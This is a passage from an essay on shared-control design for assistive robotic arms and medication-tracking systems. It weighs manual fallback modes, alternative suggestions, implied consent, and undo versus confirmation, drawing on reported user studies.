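*Exploring AI-enhanced Shared Control for an Assistive Robotic Arm* (Pascher, Kronhardt and colleagues, 2023), a separate paper by the developers of the 2023 robot-arm experiment, warns that a user can get stuck if the neural network never offers a useful movement. The simplest solution is to let the user switch off the AI and go back to changing modes by hand. This works whatever the AI has got wrong, as long as the arm and its controls still function. The developers worry that this option would make the AI seem less useful.

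Manual control with fixed modes is laborious. Laboratory participants took nearly twice as long with fixed modes as with suggestions, and pressed buttons about twice as often. For someone who presses a switch with their chin, or whose hand tires after a few minutes, doubling the presses could determine whether they finish a meal or call a caregiver. Even so, Pascher and colleagues report that people with motor impairments may prefer manual control to an autonomous robot, because they want a tool that gives them back some independence.

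For practice, a user could do one task in ten by hand. At the laboratory averages, this would add about 9% to their total time and about 11% to their button presses. They could choose when to practice, for example by moving an empty cup when they are not tired. Nobody has tested whether one task in ten is enough for users to remember the modes, and even that may be too much for some people. Making the manual modes easier to use, as Point and Go did, would reduce the effort needed both in practice and in real emergencies.

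A user can also step through the other suggestions, as on the 2023 arm, without leaving the aid. This works well when the program has identified the right object but proposes an awkward movement, and works poorly when it has the wrong object, because it calculates the other movements towards the same target. Goldau and Frese's design is safer in this respect. Its modes together cover every motion the arm can make, so a user can always reach the cup, though perhaps slowly and with unusual diagonal movements.

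Pascher and colleagues also propose letting the user turn the gripper on the spot, so that its camera captures the scene from another angle and the network computes a new suggestion. If several objects are in view, moving the gripper towards one could raise the program's confidence that the user wants that object, and moving away could lower it. Both methods take much less effort than full manual control and might well help if a bottle is hiding the cup. They would not help if the network misidentifies the cup as a bowl from every side, and a user could hardly turn the gripper while it held a full glass. The developers were still exploring these methods and reported no test of them.

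The same paper recommends, for efficiency, that the AI proceed on the user's implied consent until the user intervenes. This suits people for whom every press is an effort, but it also treats silence as agreement, even when the user has stopped checking. Such an arm would depend heavily on its fallback controls, so a user should have tried them before the first serious mistake. An installer could set up a few deliberately wrong suggestions and let the user recover from each one by stepping through the list, moving the camera and switching off the AI.

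### Undo

An aid can also act first and let the user reverse the action. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compared this design with two alternatives in a system that recognises medicines and records when people take them. One version required the user to confirm each entry before the system saved it. Another saved the entry at once and offered an undo button. The third was fully automatic and offered neither confirmation nor a routine undo.

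Of the 32 people who tried all three versions, 17 ranked undo first, 12 confirmation and 3 full automation. On a scale from 1 to 5, the 27 who answered all the relevant questions rated their sense of control at 4.01 with undo, 3.86 with confirmation and 3.14 with full automation. The undo button may not be the only reason the undo version did better than full automation, because its users also started the recognition themselves, whereas the fully automatic version started it for them.

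In interviews with 11 older adults, by contrast, five preferred full automation, three preferred undo and three preferred confirmation. Some of those who wanted full automation had poor memory or eyesight, trembling hands or trouble with small buttons, and they found repeated confirmation an extra chore. These participants most resemble the users of an assistive arm, so a design that suits the average participant could be wrong for those users.

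The study by You and Zhou measured opinions and did not test whether people would notice a wrong entry and reverse it. An undo button is useless to someone who has not seen the mistake. If the user does nothing, the mistake stands, as with a car that changes lanes unless the driver objects. Undo therefore saves effort when the action is correct but makes inattention more harmful when it is wrong.

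The button also corrected only the log. The study used placebos or empty containers, but if someone had swallowed the wrong medication, correcting the log would not have undone that. Many actions of a robot arm are easier to reverse. The arm can retrace its path through empty air, as participants in the 2023 experiment made it do by pulling the joystick back, and it can pick up a misplaced block. But it cannot undo a tea spill, a broken glass or a scald. Retracing a path is also unsafe if a person or an object has moved into it, and a car that has changed lanes may be unable to return because another car has filled the gap it left.

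An arm could therefore allow undo for movements in free space and ask for confirmation just before it pours, lets go of something fragile or touches a person. For medication, You and Zhou recommend a similar division, with undo for routine entries and explicit confirmation for rare, high-risk actions. But pouring and letting go are routine for someone who uses the arm to drink, and if the arm asks every time, the user may soon confirm without looking. Instead, the arm could pause with the cup upright and tip it only while the user holds the joystick forward, so that releasing the joystick stops the pouring. This would not recover what had already spilled, but it would keep the step that cannot be undone under the user's manual control.
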